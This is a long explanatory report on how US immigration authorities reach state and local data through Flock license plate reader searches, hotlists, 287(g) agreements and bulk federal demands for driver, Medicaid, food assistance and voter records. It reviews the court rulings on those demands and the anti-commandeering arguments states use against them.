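San Francisco allows a rough before-and-after comparison. While its cameras were open to other states, police outside California searched them about 1.6 million times over seven months, according to lawyers suing Flock. Most were probably national searches that had nothing to do with San Francisco. After Flock closed the national tool to California agencies, an audit covering roughly one year from May 2025 found 299 improper searches.

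Those searches came through the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a fusion center that the city had trusted with access to its police cameras. The center gave night-time access to analysts at the Western States Information Network, a federally funded group in Sacramento. The analysts searched for police in other states and for federal agencies, including the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). They did not know that California law prohibited these searches, according to Mission Local (2026).

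The police found no searches for ICE or any other part of DHS, and none that mentioned immigration. Many of the searches concerned serious crimes, including homicide and kidnapping, though one of the listed reasons was poaching. A drawback of California's rule is that a detective in Oregon with a murder case cannot get a sighting from San Francisco. The data could still have reached ICE indirectly. The IRS agreed in 2025 to share data with ICE and sent it the addresses of about 47,000 people.

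The 299 searches were about 0.005 percent of all searches in the period, according to the police statement in KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. In the same article, a Flock spokesman argued that the logs had worked as intended, since the city used them to find the problem. He had a point, but each search also went to between 531 and 763 other agencies. San Francisco said it was the first to discover the problem, so hundreds of departments apparently had the same entries in their logs and did not notice or report them.

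#### Florida's wildlife officers

In January 2026, police from Florida's Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission, who normally deal with boating and endangered species, ran 38 license plate searches for immigration reasons. The searches appear in the log of Ball State University in Indiana, and each covered more than 5,000 networks, according to 404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE*. The log also includes immigration searches that month by agencies in several other states, including the Texas Department of Public Safety and the Nebraska State Patrol.

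Flock replied that its product blocks such searches where state law forbids them and lets customers decide elsewhere. The log does not contradict this, because Indiana is not one of the states where Flock applies the immigration filter automatically, and a count of networks does not show whether any were in Washington or Illinois.

The log shows that even after federal accounts were closed, other agencies could still search cameras for ICE in thousands of places. Few of those communities are likely to have debated whether Florida's wildlife police should be able to do this.

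#### A filter that depends on honesty

The Florida officers were unusually frank about what they were doing. One reason they gave was "Immigration (civil/administrative) - I.C.E.", which the filter would presumably catch. If an officer enters "investigation" instead, the filter doesn't catch the search, and Elena's city returns the sighting. According to Government Technology, Phil Neff, a researcher at the University of Washington, pointed out this weakness when police in Auburn, Washington, adopted the filter.

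A criminal case in Milwaukee shows how easily an officer can give a vague reason for a personal search. Prosecutors charged an officer with searching for his girlfriend's plate 124 times and her former boyfriend's 55 times. He gave the reason as "investigation" each time, according to Senator Josh Hawley's *Why I Am Investigating Flock*.

The required list of offenses has the same flaw. Susie O'Hara, a city council member in Santa Cruz, California, worried that officers would choose a more "palatable" offense. 404 Media reported that police have also received advice to be "as vague as permissible" about their reasons. In December 2025, Flock began hiding some sensitive fields from the logs that customers see, which it said would protect officers and active investigations. The change also makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the research that exposed the problem.

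#### A list that ICE writes

ICE can also use the cameras without asking anyone to search. Flock's cameras compare each plate with "hotlists" of wanted vehicles, including lists that the FBI distributes to police. ICE alone writes one of these FBI lists, the "Immigration Violator" list. It can include plates linked to administrative warrants, which ICE officers sign without a judge.

A department that turns on this list gets an alert when a listed car passes. ICE does not receive the alert, but a local officer may call ICE or stop the car. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reports in *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) that police in Sparks, Nevada, had the list turned on even though they publicly say that immigration enforcement is a prohibited use of their cameras. EFF had answers from only 13 agencies, some of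 which had the list turned off, so nobody knows how common the practice is. A department that knows about the setting can turn the list off in a menu.

### When local police become immigration officers

Flock's main safeguards separate federal users from local ones. That distinction is becoming less useful as 287(g) agreements spread, because local officers who gain federal immigration powers under these agreements still search from local accounts.

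There were 135 agreements in January 2025, just before Trump took office, and 1,000 by September 11, according to Kocher (2025), in *ICE's 287(g) Enforcement Program Reaches 1,000 Active Agreements Across 40 States*. ICE (2026) counted 1,959 on June 15, 2026. They come in three types:

| Type | Agencies, June 2026 | Where officers use the powers |
|---|---|---|
| Jail Enforcement Model | 179 | In jails and prisons |
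| Warrant Service Officer | 507 | In jails and prisons, to serve ICE's administrative warrants |
| Task Force Model | 1,273 | On the street, during ordinary police work |

The third type matters most for plate readers. ICE abandoned it in 2012 after the Justice Department found racial profiling and other abuses in places that used it, and the Trump administration revived it in January 2025. By October 1, 2026, more than 1,850 agencies had joined, according to *Force Multiplied* (Silveira and Rose, 2026), published by the immigration reform group FWD.us. Silveira and Rose estimate that these agencies have about 29,000 officers with immigration powers. ICE's deportation branch has 11,600 deportation officers.

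One reason for the growth is that ICE offers agencies $60,000 a year for each deputized officer. Another is that some agencies have to sign agreements. Belger (2026) reports in *What ICE agreements mean for county jails across Texas* that the governors of Florida and Texas have required local police to do so, and that a Texas law set a deadline of December 1, 2026, for the sheriffs it covers.

Officers working under these agreements made more than 47,000 immigration arrests between January 2025 and August 2026, about half of them in Florida and Texas, according to NPR's *Partnerships between ICE and local police surge, report finds* (2026). Nobody has published how many of those arrests began with a plate reader, or how many of the agencies use Flock. Even so, far more officers could now lawfully run an immigration search themselves.

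Before the expansion, an officer who ran a side-door search was usually doing someone a favor. The trooper who described such searches to the Washington Examiner was responding to calls from ICE officers. A deputized officer can run searches for their own immigration cases, which leaves no federal request for an auditor to find. Federal agents would still gain from having their own accounts, so Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union overstated this a little when he told 404 Media that the expansion had made the question of federal access "almost moot". But if a city turns off federal sharing and leaves national search on, the more important route to its data stays open.

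### Which remedies worked

The largest failures came from settings, and changing the settings fixed most of them. San Francisco's results are the best evidence for this, and Washington's are similar but less clear. The researchers found only three agencies with no sign of Border Patrol or side-door searches, and concluded that all three limited access to police within the state. Their table casts doubt on this for Kittitas County, which had listed out-of-state organizations and supplied only one month of logs. The Olympia and Mount Vernon police departments are better examples because each had seven months of logs with no sign of these searches.

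A city's list of sharing partners is not enough to confirm that its data is safe. Renton and Prosser listed no agencies outside Washington, but the Border Patrol searched both cities' data. City officials also need to check whether national search is turned on and read the log of outside searches. Police in Kent, Auburn and Renton changed their access rules after the University of Washington study, according to the Kent Reporter's *Kent Police change access to Flock cameras after UW report*.

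Limiting sharing to in-state agencies does not stop officers within the state who are willing to run immigration searches. Audits in Santa Cruz found that police elsewhere in California had run what appeared to be immigration searches. In Washington, HSI agents reportedly emailed groups of local officers in June 2025 to ask for Flock searches, and officers from several departments ran them.

Preventing those failures requires rules for officers and penalties for breaking them. San Francisco Police Department's *26-011 ALPR Data Searches*, a fairly strict example, prohibits officers, including those on joint task forces, from running searches for federal or out-of-state agencies. It does let an officer tell federal agents that there is a lead and bring them along to follow it, as long as the officer does not share the plate data itself. Determined federal agents could still learn a good deal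 this way.

State laws have helped most when somebody checks compliance. The Illinois audit covered only 12 agencies, but it led Flock to stop a national program. California's law is stricter on paper because it bans all sharing outside the state, so nobody has to prove the purpose of a search. But out-of-state police still searched California camera data on a huge scale before anyone stopped them.

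California's penalties are also weak. In September 2026 the San Jose police said that an officer had searched for a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence, and had told the cousin where she was. The department fired him. He did not face criminal charges, partly because the state's law on unauthorized database searches does not cover plate readers, according to *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026). Missouri's governor ordered monthly audits that fall and asked legislators to add "very serious consequences" for violations.

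No other state's law can make Florida's police stop searching, though. A state can only block their access to its own cameras or require the vendor to block it. Virginia's new law puts the requirement on the vendor. In July 2025 Flock ended all out-of-state sharing by Virginia agencies and began to require a case number for every search there. Before that, logs from five Virginia counties contained about 50 immigration-related searches in less than a year.

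#### Canceling the contract

Cities that no longer trust the settings can take the cameras down. *ALPR Camera Contract Cancelations* (2026), a list kept by the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm, had 284 entries by fall 2026. It leaves out places that only paused their cameras or changed vendors. Flock has said that it gains many more police customers than it loses.

Some of these cities dropped Flock before they could learn whether tighter settings would work. In late 2025 the police in Flagstaff, Arizona, left both the national and the statewide search, cut their sharing to two local agencies and halved the time they kept the data. Residents still objected, and the mayor, Becky Daggett, concluded that the community had lost trust in Flock. The council ended the contract, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026).

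Cancellation stops every route through the city's own cameras, including the hotlist and the side door. It also takes away a tool police value for finding stolen cars and suspects. It does not affect cameras that belong to the next town or a shopping mall, so Elena could still pass several on her way to work. A city that replaces Flock with another vendor has to check the new settings just as carefully, as Forest Park's experience with Motorola shows.

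Even taking the cameras down can be difficult. Evanston, Illinois, ordered Flock to shut off its 19 plate readers after the state audit. According to Techdirt, Flock removed some and then reinstalled them, apparently without the city's permission, and the city sent a cease-and-desist order. Flock argued that Evanston was breaking its contract.

Resistance has spread beyond sanctuary states. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras, according to EFF's *Texas and Florida Step Back from ALPRs* (2026). County sheriff's offices are not state agencies, so the order would probably not stop Johnson County from running another national search.

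## What happens when the federal government demands a whole database?

Judges have usually stopped a transfer, at least for now, when states sued before it happened. When federal agencies already had the records, judges have allowed some sharing and tried to limit the rest. In the largest such case, over Medicaid, ICE still ended up with data on millions of people that the judge had put off limits.

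A bulk transfer gives the receiving agency everyone's records, whereas a plate search or an Nlets query moves only one. The agency can then search the records, copy them and match them with other files without leaving a trace on any state computer. In a brief against a DHS subpoena, the Colorado Attorney General (2026) lists five kinds of state records that the Trump administration has sought: food stamp files, Medicaid files, voter rolls, welfare files and the index of commercial drivers. The states call this an attempt to build a "nationwide surveillance system". Federal agencies usually describe the demands as oversight of programs they pay for.

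### The federal argument for access

The federal government argues that an agency that funds or oversees a program may see the program's records. It also argues that once a federal agency has a record, the agency may give it to DHS, and sometimes must.

The argument about funding differs by program. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the Transportation Department's truck safety agency, said its contract entitled it to the drivers' index. In a case about cash welfare, government lawyers cited a law that lets agencies arrange "additional audits". President Trump's order on information silos rests on the same idea, which is reasonable up to a point, since an agency that can't look at any files can't tell whether a state paid the right people. But an auditor can often work from a sample or look up particular people without keeping a copy of everything.

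The federal government has had more success in court defending the transfer of records to DHS, largely because of the 1952 statute on noncitizens' whereabouts. Judge Vince Chhabria, who is hearing the Medicaid case in San Francisco, wrote in August 2025 that there did not appear to be anything "categorically unlawful" about DHS getting data from other agencies for immigration enforcement, although his order went against the government (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). After a later ruling, an HHS spokeswoman said the department had "acted entirely within its legal authority" (Helsel and Kottke, *Basic Medicaid data can be shared with ICE*, 2026).

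### Blocked before transfer: the truck drivers' index

Congress ordered the creation of the Commercial Driver's License Information System in 1986 because truckers were getting licenses from several states. In some states, nearly a third of commercial drivers had more than one license, which let them spread their traffic violations across licenses and keep a good record on each. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), a nonprofit, has run the system's index for the Transportation Department since 1988.

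The index holds only a driver's name, birth date, sex, license number, Social Security number (or a substitute), and the state that has the full file. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), when a trucker applies for a license in Illinois, the licensing office searches the index by Social Security number, or by name and birth date. If the trucker once had a commercial license in California, the index points to California, and a link between the two states' computers fetches the driving history without adding it to the index.

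This design protects drivers in two ways. Anyone who copied the index would get no driving histories or home addresses. Nobody can copy it by searching, because each search has to identify one person and can't return, for example, every driver named Smith. FMCSA can run the same searches as the states, but it had to go to AAMVA for the whole index.

The index would still be useful to ICE because it has about 17 million license numbers. With a license number, an agent can request a driver's full record through Nlets from any state that has not blocked the agency.

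#### How AAMVA came to agree

On June 25, 2026, FMCSA asked AAMVA for five years of index records. It also asked when the Social Security number had been removed from any record without one. AAMVA said it had never received a demand like this. It asked which agencies would use the records and for what, and warned that a federal copy would probably fall under the Privacy Act. FMCSA replied that it would use the data to oversee licensing and would handle Privacy Act compliance itself.

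According to the states' complaint, FMCSA threatened at a July 23 meeting to end all of AAMVA's federal grants and contracts unless AAMVA said by the next day whether it would produce the records. AAMVA gave in on July 24 and promised to deliver the data around August 17. It also asked the Transportation Department to confirm in writing that AAMVA was acting at the department's direction, perhaps to protect itself from lawsuits.

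DHS wanted the same records for immigration enforcement. It subpoenaed AAMVA when AAMVA did not immediately comply with FMCSA, then withdrew the subpoena once AAMVA agreed. After nearly two dozen states objected, AAMVA considered sending only the records of states that had not objected. DHS then issued a new subpoena. On August 11, FMCSA gave AAMVA until August 17 to hand over everything or lose its federal funding, including about $10 million for the index.

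The threat to a small nonprofit also threatened every state, because federal law makes states check the index before they issue a commercial license. A state that doesn't take part can lose up to 8 percent of some of its federal highway money. Many states also check the index before issuing ordinary licenses. AAMVA told the court that a shutdown could stop states from issuing any driver's licenses.

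#### The August 20 order

The states sued on August 13, and a federal judge in Alexandria, Virginia, froze the demand the same day. A week later the judge issued a temporary restraining order. To get it, the states had to show that they would probably win and that waiting would cause irreparable harm, which a later victory could not undo. The *Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia found that the demand probably broke several laws.

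| Law | What it requires | Where the demand probably failed |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1986 | The Transportation Department must consult the states in running the index | FMCSA consulted none of them, and argued that it did not have to |
| Driver's Privacy Protection Act | An agency may get Social Security numbers from driver records only for a few uses, including carrying out its own functions | FMCSA could not explain how a full copy would help it, and planned to pass the data to DHS |
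| Privacy Act | An agency must announce a new system of records, keep only what it needs and limit disclosure to other agencies | The demand probably broke all three rules |
| Administrative Procedure Act | An agency must give sensible reasons for what it does and weigh the important costs | FMCSA gave generic reasons and ignored the harm to drivers' privacy |
| Spending Clause of the Constitution | States must have clear notice of a condition when they accept federal money | Nothing told states that taking highway money meant giving up their records |

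The Transportation Department's own documents weakened its case. A 2005 policy said that FMCSA did not control the records, and a policy statement from May 18, 2026, about five weeks before the demand, described them as "owned by each state".

The ruling on the driver privacy law could matter most for other databases. The law is broadly worded, letting a government agency have driver data "in carrying out its functions", but the judge read it as requiring an actual use. FMCSA could already look up individual drivers and audit state files, and at the hearing its lawyers could not name anything it needed the full copy to do. The states cited a 2012 appeals court decision, *Senne v. Village of Palatine*, which held that every piece of information an agency gets under this exception has to serve the agency's purpose. Few agencies need every field about every person, so a strict version of that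 rule would make bulk demands hard to justify.

This reading may help less against DHS itself. The judge objected to FMCSA passing the data along, partly because immigration enforcement isn't FMCSA's job. DHS does enforce immigration law, so it could claim its own use for the data. It would still have to explain why it needs the Social Security numbers of 17 million drivers, most of them no doubt citizens. The judge postponed AAMVA's deadline for answering the DHS subpoena without deciding whether the subpoena was lawful.

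Contracts with AAMVA also protected four of the plaintiffs (Illinois, California, Maine and the District of Columbia) by limiting what AAMVA could do with their data. AAMVA conceded that complying with the demand could breach those contracts. Any state could ask for a similar contract.

The restraining order barred AAMVA from sending the suing states' records to any federal agency and barred the government from punishing AAMVA or those states. It did not mention the records of states that had not sued.

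On September 17 the judge replaced it with a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case continues. The government appealed on October 8 and asked for the injunction to be paused, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Unlawful Demand for Commercial Driver License Data* (2026). Law360 reported that the Justice Department based this request on jurisdiction, arguing that the Virginia court probably had no power to hear the lawsuit. In August the government had argued that challenges like this one belong in an appeals court from the start. The judge disagreed because FMCSA's letter was neither a regulation nor a formal order. If the appeals court sides with the government on jurisdiction, the states could lose the injunction without any ruling on whether the demand was legal.

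### Limited after transfer: Medicaid

In the Medicaid case, CMS already had the enrollment data. In June 2025 it started giving the data to ICE without telling the states, and a formal agreement followed in July. The states alleged that the agreement opened databases with the records of more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. Judge Chhabria thought that ICE mainly wanted the current addresses of people in the country unlawfully, but that CMS seemed to have given it "unfettered access" to everything about everyone.

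#### The two orders of 2025

Chhabria based his August 12 order on how CMS and ICE had changed their policy. They had dropped their old promises about Medicaid data without considering the effects on patients, hospitals or states. He barred DHS from using the suing states' data for immigration enforcement, including data it already had, until the agencies made the decision properly.

He was "somewhat skeptical" of the states' Spending Clause claim, the kind that succeeded in Virginia a year later. The difference probably lies in what the states had reason to expect. The Transportation Department had written that it did not control the drivers' index, whereas the statutes on sharing data with immigration authorities were in force throughout.

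The order covered only the 20 states that had sued by then. Chhabria noted that the states could have asked him to suspend the policy nationwide but had asked only about their own data. Wisconsin and Kentucky joined the lawsuit in late August, and he extended the order to them in September.

In November the agencies explained the new policy in a CMS notice and an ICE memo. In his December 29 order, Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that the documents were "hardly masterpieces" but good enough to support sharing basic information. The states had argued that DHS's right to ask for data did not give CMS the power to hand it over. He replied that the right would be meaningless if CMS could refuse. He also found that the federal health privacy rules known as HIPAA and the Privacy Act both have exceptions for law enforcement.

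The order let CMS share six facts from the suing states' Medicaid files, and only about noncitizens who were not living in the country lawfully:

- citizenship
- immigration status
- address
- phone number
- date of birth
- Medicaid ID number

Elena, whose visa has expired, fits that description. CMS could give ICE her address and phone number, but not the surgeon's notes on her appendix. CMS still could not share files on citizens and lawful permanent residents. If it could not separate the information it was allowed to share from the rest, it could not share any of it.

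Chhabria blocked everything else because the government could not say what else it wanted. At a December hearing, its lawyers told him that the ICE memo covered only people who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, but in a later brief they wrote that the memo did not rule out getting information about citizens.

#### The wrong file, twice

The August ban expired on January 5, 2026. On January 7 CMS sent ICE a file on millions of people, including many who were in the country legally. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included citizens.

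The states asked Chhabria in March to enforce his order. At a hearing on April 30, the government agreed to stop using the 22 states' data for immigration enforcement until he clarified the order's limits, according to *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight* (Adlin, 2026). Chhabria warned that if the government could not be "sufficiently careful" with the data, it could not use it. In late May he paused the sharing himself, which barred HHS from giving DHS any Medicaid data from the suing states, according to *Administration Update* (Kozminski, 2026).

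Court filings reported by NPR then revealed more mistakes. While sending ICE data from states outside the lawsuit, CMS accidentally sent the January file again. An ICE section chief, Alberto Briseno, told the court that staff had deleted the file and not used it for law enforcement. A day later, ICE searched more widely and found that half a dozen users still had copies of the file from January. Briseno said he knew of no others but conceded that ICE could not promise it had found every version.

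ICE had also given the January file to Palantir, whose ELITE tool shows agents where to find people they may deport. When the states asked how the government had made sure that Palantir and other contractors had deleted the file, officials answered that ICE had shared it in a Microsoft Teams chat and that it was no longer there. Removing it from the chat would not delete any copies already downloaded. The officials also produced a redacted transcript in which ICE staff appear to ask Palantir to delete the file.

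ICE found the leftover copies itself and told the judge, but the states would probably have learned none of this without the lawsuit. Briseno's assurance about law enforcement concerned the second transfer, so it leaves open what officers did with the file between January and the states' complaint in March. Deleting the file would not undo any arrest officers made using an address from it.

#### Who is covered now

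While these mistakes were coming out, the government asked Chhabria to widen the order to cover data on potentially every immigrant without some form of permanent status. That would include students, temporary workers and others allowed to stay for a limited time.

On September 3 the judge ruled that ICE may not have data on people with valid, unexpired visas. Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* reports that he also doubted whether ICE should get data on people with Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) or Temporary Protected Status. DACA shields from deportation some immigrants who came as children, and Temporary Protected Status lets people from countries in crisis stay for a time. "I don't understand the magic of permanently in that context," he said. He told the two sides to work out the details.

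The allowed information is still the six facts, and the people most clearly exposed are those like Elena who have no current permission to stay. The order depends on CMS knowing who these people are. A person's status can change after enrollment, and the Medicaid file may not be updated, so some errors seem likely even if everyone is careful.

This order does not protect residents of the states that did not sue, and it is unclear what CMS has sent about them. The National Health Law Program (2026), an advocacy group, sued for the records in April, arguing that the agencies had never disclosed the full scope of the sharing.

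### Still contested: food assistance and voter rolls

States run the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees it. USDA demanded data on millions of recipients and threatened to stop paying the administrative costs of states that refused. *Trump administration cannot force states to supply food stamp data* (Raymond, 2026) reports that Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal court in San Francisco blocked the cutoff for 22 states on February 26, 2026. California alone stood to lose up to $338 million a quarter.

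The dispute is about how two parts of the food assistance law fit together. One gives USDA access to state records under data protocols that it negotiates with each state. The other requires states to protect applicants' information and limits who may receive it. USDA argued that the two operate independently and that the states were using talks over the protocols as an excuse to stall. JURIST's *US federal court blocks SNAP funding cuts* reports that Chesney found USDA's proposed protocols would probably let it share the data with people Congress had not authorized to receive it. On her reading, the limits on disclosure also apply when USDA asks for access.

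These limits are stronger than the ones in the Medicaid case because the states still hold the files, and the 1952 statute does not cover records held by states. If USDA got a copy, DHS could ask USDA for it, and the government could make the argument that worked for Medicaid.

The federal government has also sued Michigan for SNAP applicants' records. In October 2026 the judge paused the suit because the California court was considering the same "core legal issue" in a case that Michigan had joined, according to Law360's *Feds' Mich. SNAP Records Fight Paused Pending Calif. Ruling*. The pause leaves Michigan's files where they are, and the California court will probably rule first.

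#### Voter rolls

The federal government has also sought voter files from states. In *United States v. Weber* (2026), a federal judge in California considered a demand that included millions of voters' driver's license numbers. The judge held that the driver privacy law's exception for government use did not cover the demand because the government had not said how it would use all of the numbers. The states cited this ruling in the truck drivers' case, and the Virginia judge reasoned in a similar way a few months later. Both are trial court decisions, which judges elsewhere do not have to follow.

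But the federal government also has its own records to check voters against. In 2025 DHS expanded SAVE, the system agencies use to check immigration status, into a national tool for checking whether voters are citizens. The League of Women Voters, other groups and five unnamed voters sued. According to Democracy Docket's *Judge 'Doubts the Lawfulness' of Trump's Voter Purge Database*, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan wrote in November 2025 that she "doubts the lawfulness" of the changes but refused to suspend them. Mealey's *Stay Denied Due To No Irreparable Injury Showing In Centralized Database Case* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable injury, because DHS had already made the changes.

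Other plaintiffs failed because they sued too soon. In March 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to prepare lists of citizens for use in elections. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to block the order because the agencies had not yet made any list that left out a particular voter or issued a final rule that affected the plaintiffs. The judge invited them to return to court if that happened.

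### Why the challengers lost on cash welfare

The clearest defeat for opponents of sharing came on September 3, 2026, the day of Chhabria's Medicaid hearing, in a case about Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, which gives cash to poor families with children. States must send the federal government personal information about recipients and their household members. Congress allowed HHS to use that information only for narrow purposes, according to the complaint in the case, EPIC's *Make the Road States v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026).

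In June 2026 HHS published a notice that let it collect information about these families from more sources and share it with other bodies for "program integrity". The notice relied on a part of the Privacy Act that permits "routine uses" of a record without the person's consent. A routine use must be compatible with the agency's purpose in collecting the record, as Sooknanan explained in the SAVE opinion (posted by League of Women Voters, 2025). In practice the agency writes its own list of routine uses, and this requirement has little effect unless someone challenges the list in court.

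EPIC sued with two other nonprofits, Common Cause and Make the Road States. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Make the Road States v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) shows that Judge Eric Komitee in Brooklyn pressed the government to say which legal duty the new sharing would serve. The government's lawyers then cited the law on extra audits. Komitee still refused to block the plan. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports that he found the nonprofits had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm, even though the plan would let HHS share their information with DHS.

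The nonprofits had a harder job than the states in the Virginia case. HHS already had much of the data, so the nonprofits had to show that letting more officials see it would hurt recipients. Judges in other data cases have held that access to a file by unauthorized officials is not, by itself, an irreparable injury. States can point to damage to their own work. In the Virginia case, they stood to lose the system they use to issue commercial licenses. In the Medicaid case, they had evidence from their health officials that frightened families were leaving the program and that hospitals were treating more patients without payment.

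The judges also seem to disagree about privacy. The Virginia judge wrote that large disclosures of sensitive information often count as irreparable harm. The harm was easier to see because FMCSA had admitted that it would share the data with DHS and had not promised to keep it confidential.

Twenty-three states and the District of Columbia filed their own suit in Washington, D.C., over the welfare data on the same day as the nonprofits. They claim losses that only states have, such as the cost of complying and the loss of recipients' trust. Two weeks later they added DHS as a defendant and challenged a September 2025 data transfer, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Administration for Children and Families* (2026). If DHS already has some of the data, the states may face the problem that defeated the SAVE challenge. Chief Judge James Boasberg scheduled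 a September 24 hearing on their request for an injunction.

### Is it better to stop a transfer than to limit it afterward?

The results so far suggest that it is, though timing is not the only thing that separates these cases.

| Records | Who held them when the case began | Who challenged the government | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial drivers' index | AAMVA, for the states | States | Judge blocked the demand, and the government appealed |
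| SNAP files | States | States | Judge blocked the funding cutoff for 22 states |
| California voter file | California | California, which the government sued | Judge found that the driver privacy law did not allow the demand |
| Medicaid files | CMS, with data already at ICE | States | Judge allowed six facts about some people, and CMS and ICE broke the limits |
| Cash welfare files | HHS | Nonprofits | Judge let the plan go ahead |
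| SAVE | DHS | Nonprofits and voters | Judge doubted that it was legal but left it running |

In every case where the state or its nonprofit still held the records, the government has lost at the first stage. But those cases differ from the Medicaid case in the laws involved as well as the timing. If the states had sued over Medicaid in May 2025, before ICE received anything, Chhabria would probably still have let CMS share Elena's address eventually, because his reading of the 1952 statute depends on CMS having the record, not on whether ICE has seen it. An early lawsuit would, however, have kept the medical records and citizens' data from ICE, and nobody would have had to search for copies.

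So whether DHS can get a record depends largely on who holds it, and the timing of a lawsuit affects whether a judge can enforce the limits. Before a transfer, a judge can order one custodian not to send a file and easily see whether it obeyed, but afterward the judge has to trust the agency to find and delete copies on its own computers and its contractors'.

States can sue in time to stop a transfer only if they learn of it beforehand. AAMVA wrote to state licensing officials on July 27, three weeks before it planned to hand over the records, which gave the states time to object and get to court. CMS gave no such warning in 2025. A state could write a notice requirement into its contracts with companies and nonprofits that hold its data, but it has less power to demand notice from a federal agency that runs the program.

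An early court victory can also be short-lived. The August 2025 Medicaid order rested on the agencies' failure to explain their decision, and it lasted less than five months, until they had written an explanation that the judge accepted. FMCSA could try the same approach by publishing a Privacy Act notice, consulting the states and giving better reasons. The states' ownership of the records and their contracts with AAMVA would be harder to overcome. FMCSA might try to make handing over the index a condition of accepting next year's highway money. The states could then no longer argue that they had no notice, and would have to challenge the condition on other grounds.

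## How far do the courts protect a state's refusal?

Federal trial judges have protected a state's refusal well, as long as the state still holds the record and nobody has subpoenaed it. Federal Limits (2026), in *The Ledger*, lists eleven Justice Department suits against sanctuary policies that judges had rejected since July 2025. The group behind the list is an advocacy organization that grades states on limits to federal power. A judge in Brooklyn rejected another suit, against New York City, on October 15, 2026. But the judges gave different reasons, the government has appealed some of the rulings, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether Congress may order a state to hand over information.

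### The anti-commandeering argument

The states rely on three Supreme Court decisions, about radioactive waste, gun sales and sports betting. Their argument has four steps.

1. Congress may regulate people, but it may not order a state to regulate them. A 1985 law told states that failed to arrange for the disposal of radioactive waste to either regulate it as Congress directed or take ownership of it. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Court struck down that choice, though it let Congress reward cooperative states with money.
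2. Congress may not give orders to state and local officers either, even for small tasks. In *Printz* (1997), the case about background checks on gun buyers, the government argued that the checks took little effort, and the Court refused to weigh the effort against the benefit.
3. Forbidding a state to act is no different from ordering it to act. A 1992 law barred most states from legalizing sports betting. When New Jersey tried to do so, the sports leagues argued that the law didn't make the state do anything. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court called that distinction "empty" and struck down the law.
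4. A federal law overrides a state law only if it regulates private people. This also comes from *Murphy*. A law that speaks only to state governments is an order to them, whatever Congress calls it.

If all four steps are right, Congress cannot make Elena's county hold her for ICE, and it cannot cancel a county rule against holding her.

Conservative states use the same argument to keep their police out of federal gun enforcement. A 2021 Missouri law declared some federal gun laws invalid and let people sue police departments that helped enforce them. A federal appeals court struck the law down in 2024, reasoning that Missouri could withhold its help but could not do so by declaring federal law void.

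### Is handing over a record the same as running a program?

The argument is least certain when the federal government wants information. In *Printz*, the Court did not rule on laws that only require states to provide it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who joined the majority, cited one such law, which requires police to report missing children to the Justice Department.

States can answer that the checks in *Printz* were mostly record searches, in which a sheriff looked through the available files and decided whether a sale was legal. If Congress ordered Washington to look up Elena's registration whenever ICE asked, the state would do similar work for a different federal program. The information also matters more to ICE than the labor does, since an agent who has the owner's name can make the arrest without the state's help.

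The Court reasoned that Congress should pay for its own programs and take the blame for them, and that reasoning applies here too. If immigrants stopped applying for licenses because the DMV answered ICE's requests, people would probably complain about untested drivers to the governor rather than to Congress.

The federal government can reply that a report does not use a state's power over its residents, because no deputy arrests or questions anyone. States already send the federal government a great deal of data. If every duty to report were commandeering, all of these duties would be open to constitutional challenge, including the federal law that requires police to report missing children.

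The federal government's best precedent is *Reno v. Condon* (2000). South Carolina challenged the Driver's Privacy Protection Act, arguing that its employees would have to learn and apply a complicated federal law. The Court unanimously upheld the act, reasoning that it regulated states as owners of databases and did not make them regulate their own residents or help enforce federal law against private people. The act also requires states to disclose driver data for a few purposes, such as safety recalls and car theft, and the Court mentioned this without objecting.

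*Condon* may give the government only limited support. The act mostly stops states from releasing data, and South Carolina did not separately challenge the part that requires disclosure. The Court also stressed that the act covers private companies that resell driver data as well as states, and in *Murphy* it explained the result mainly on that ground. A law ordering only state agencies to answer ICE would lack this feature. It would also require states to help enforce federal law, because finding people to deport is enforcement, and the Court had noted that the act in *Condon* did not require such help.

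The federal side probably has the better argument in disputes over an occasional report, and the states probably have the better one in disputes over permanent access for immigration agents. But that distinction isn't in the precedents, and a justice who cares most about federal power over immigration could reasonably reject it.

### Section 1373 since 1999

Section 1373 forbids states to ban the sharing of citizenship and immigration status, but Congress has not ordered states to give ICE their records. The litigation has therefore been about whether forbidding such a ban counts as an order to the states.

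New York City lost the first major case. A 1989 mayoral order had barred city employees from reporting people's immigration status to federal authorities, with exceptions such as suspected crimes. The city sued after Congress passed Section 1373 and a similar law, Section 1644, in 1996. In 1999 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, upheld both statutes on their face, meaning that it rejected the argument that they were invalid in every application.

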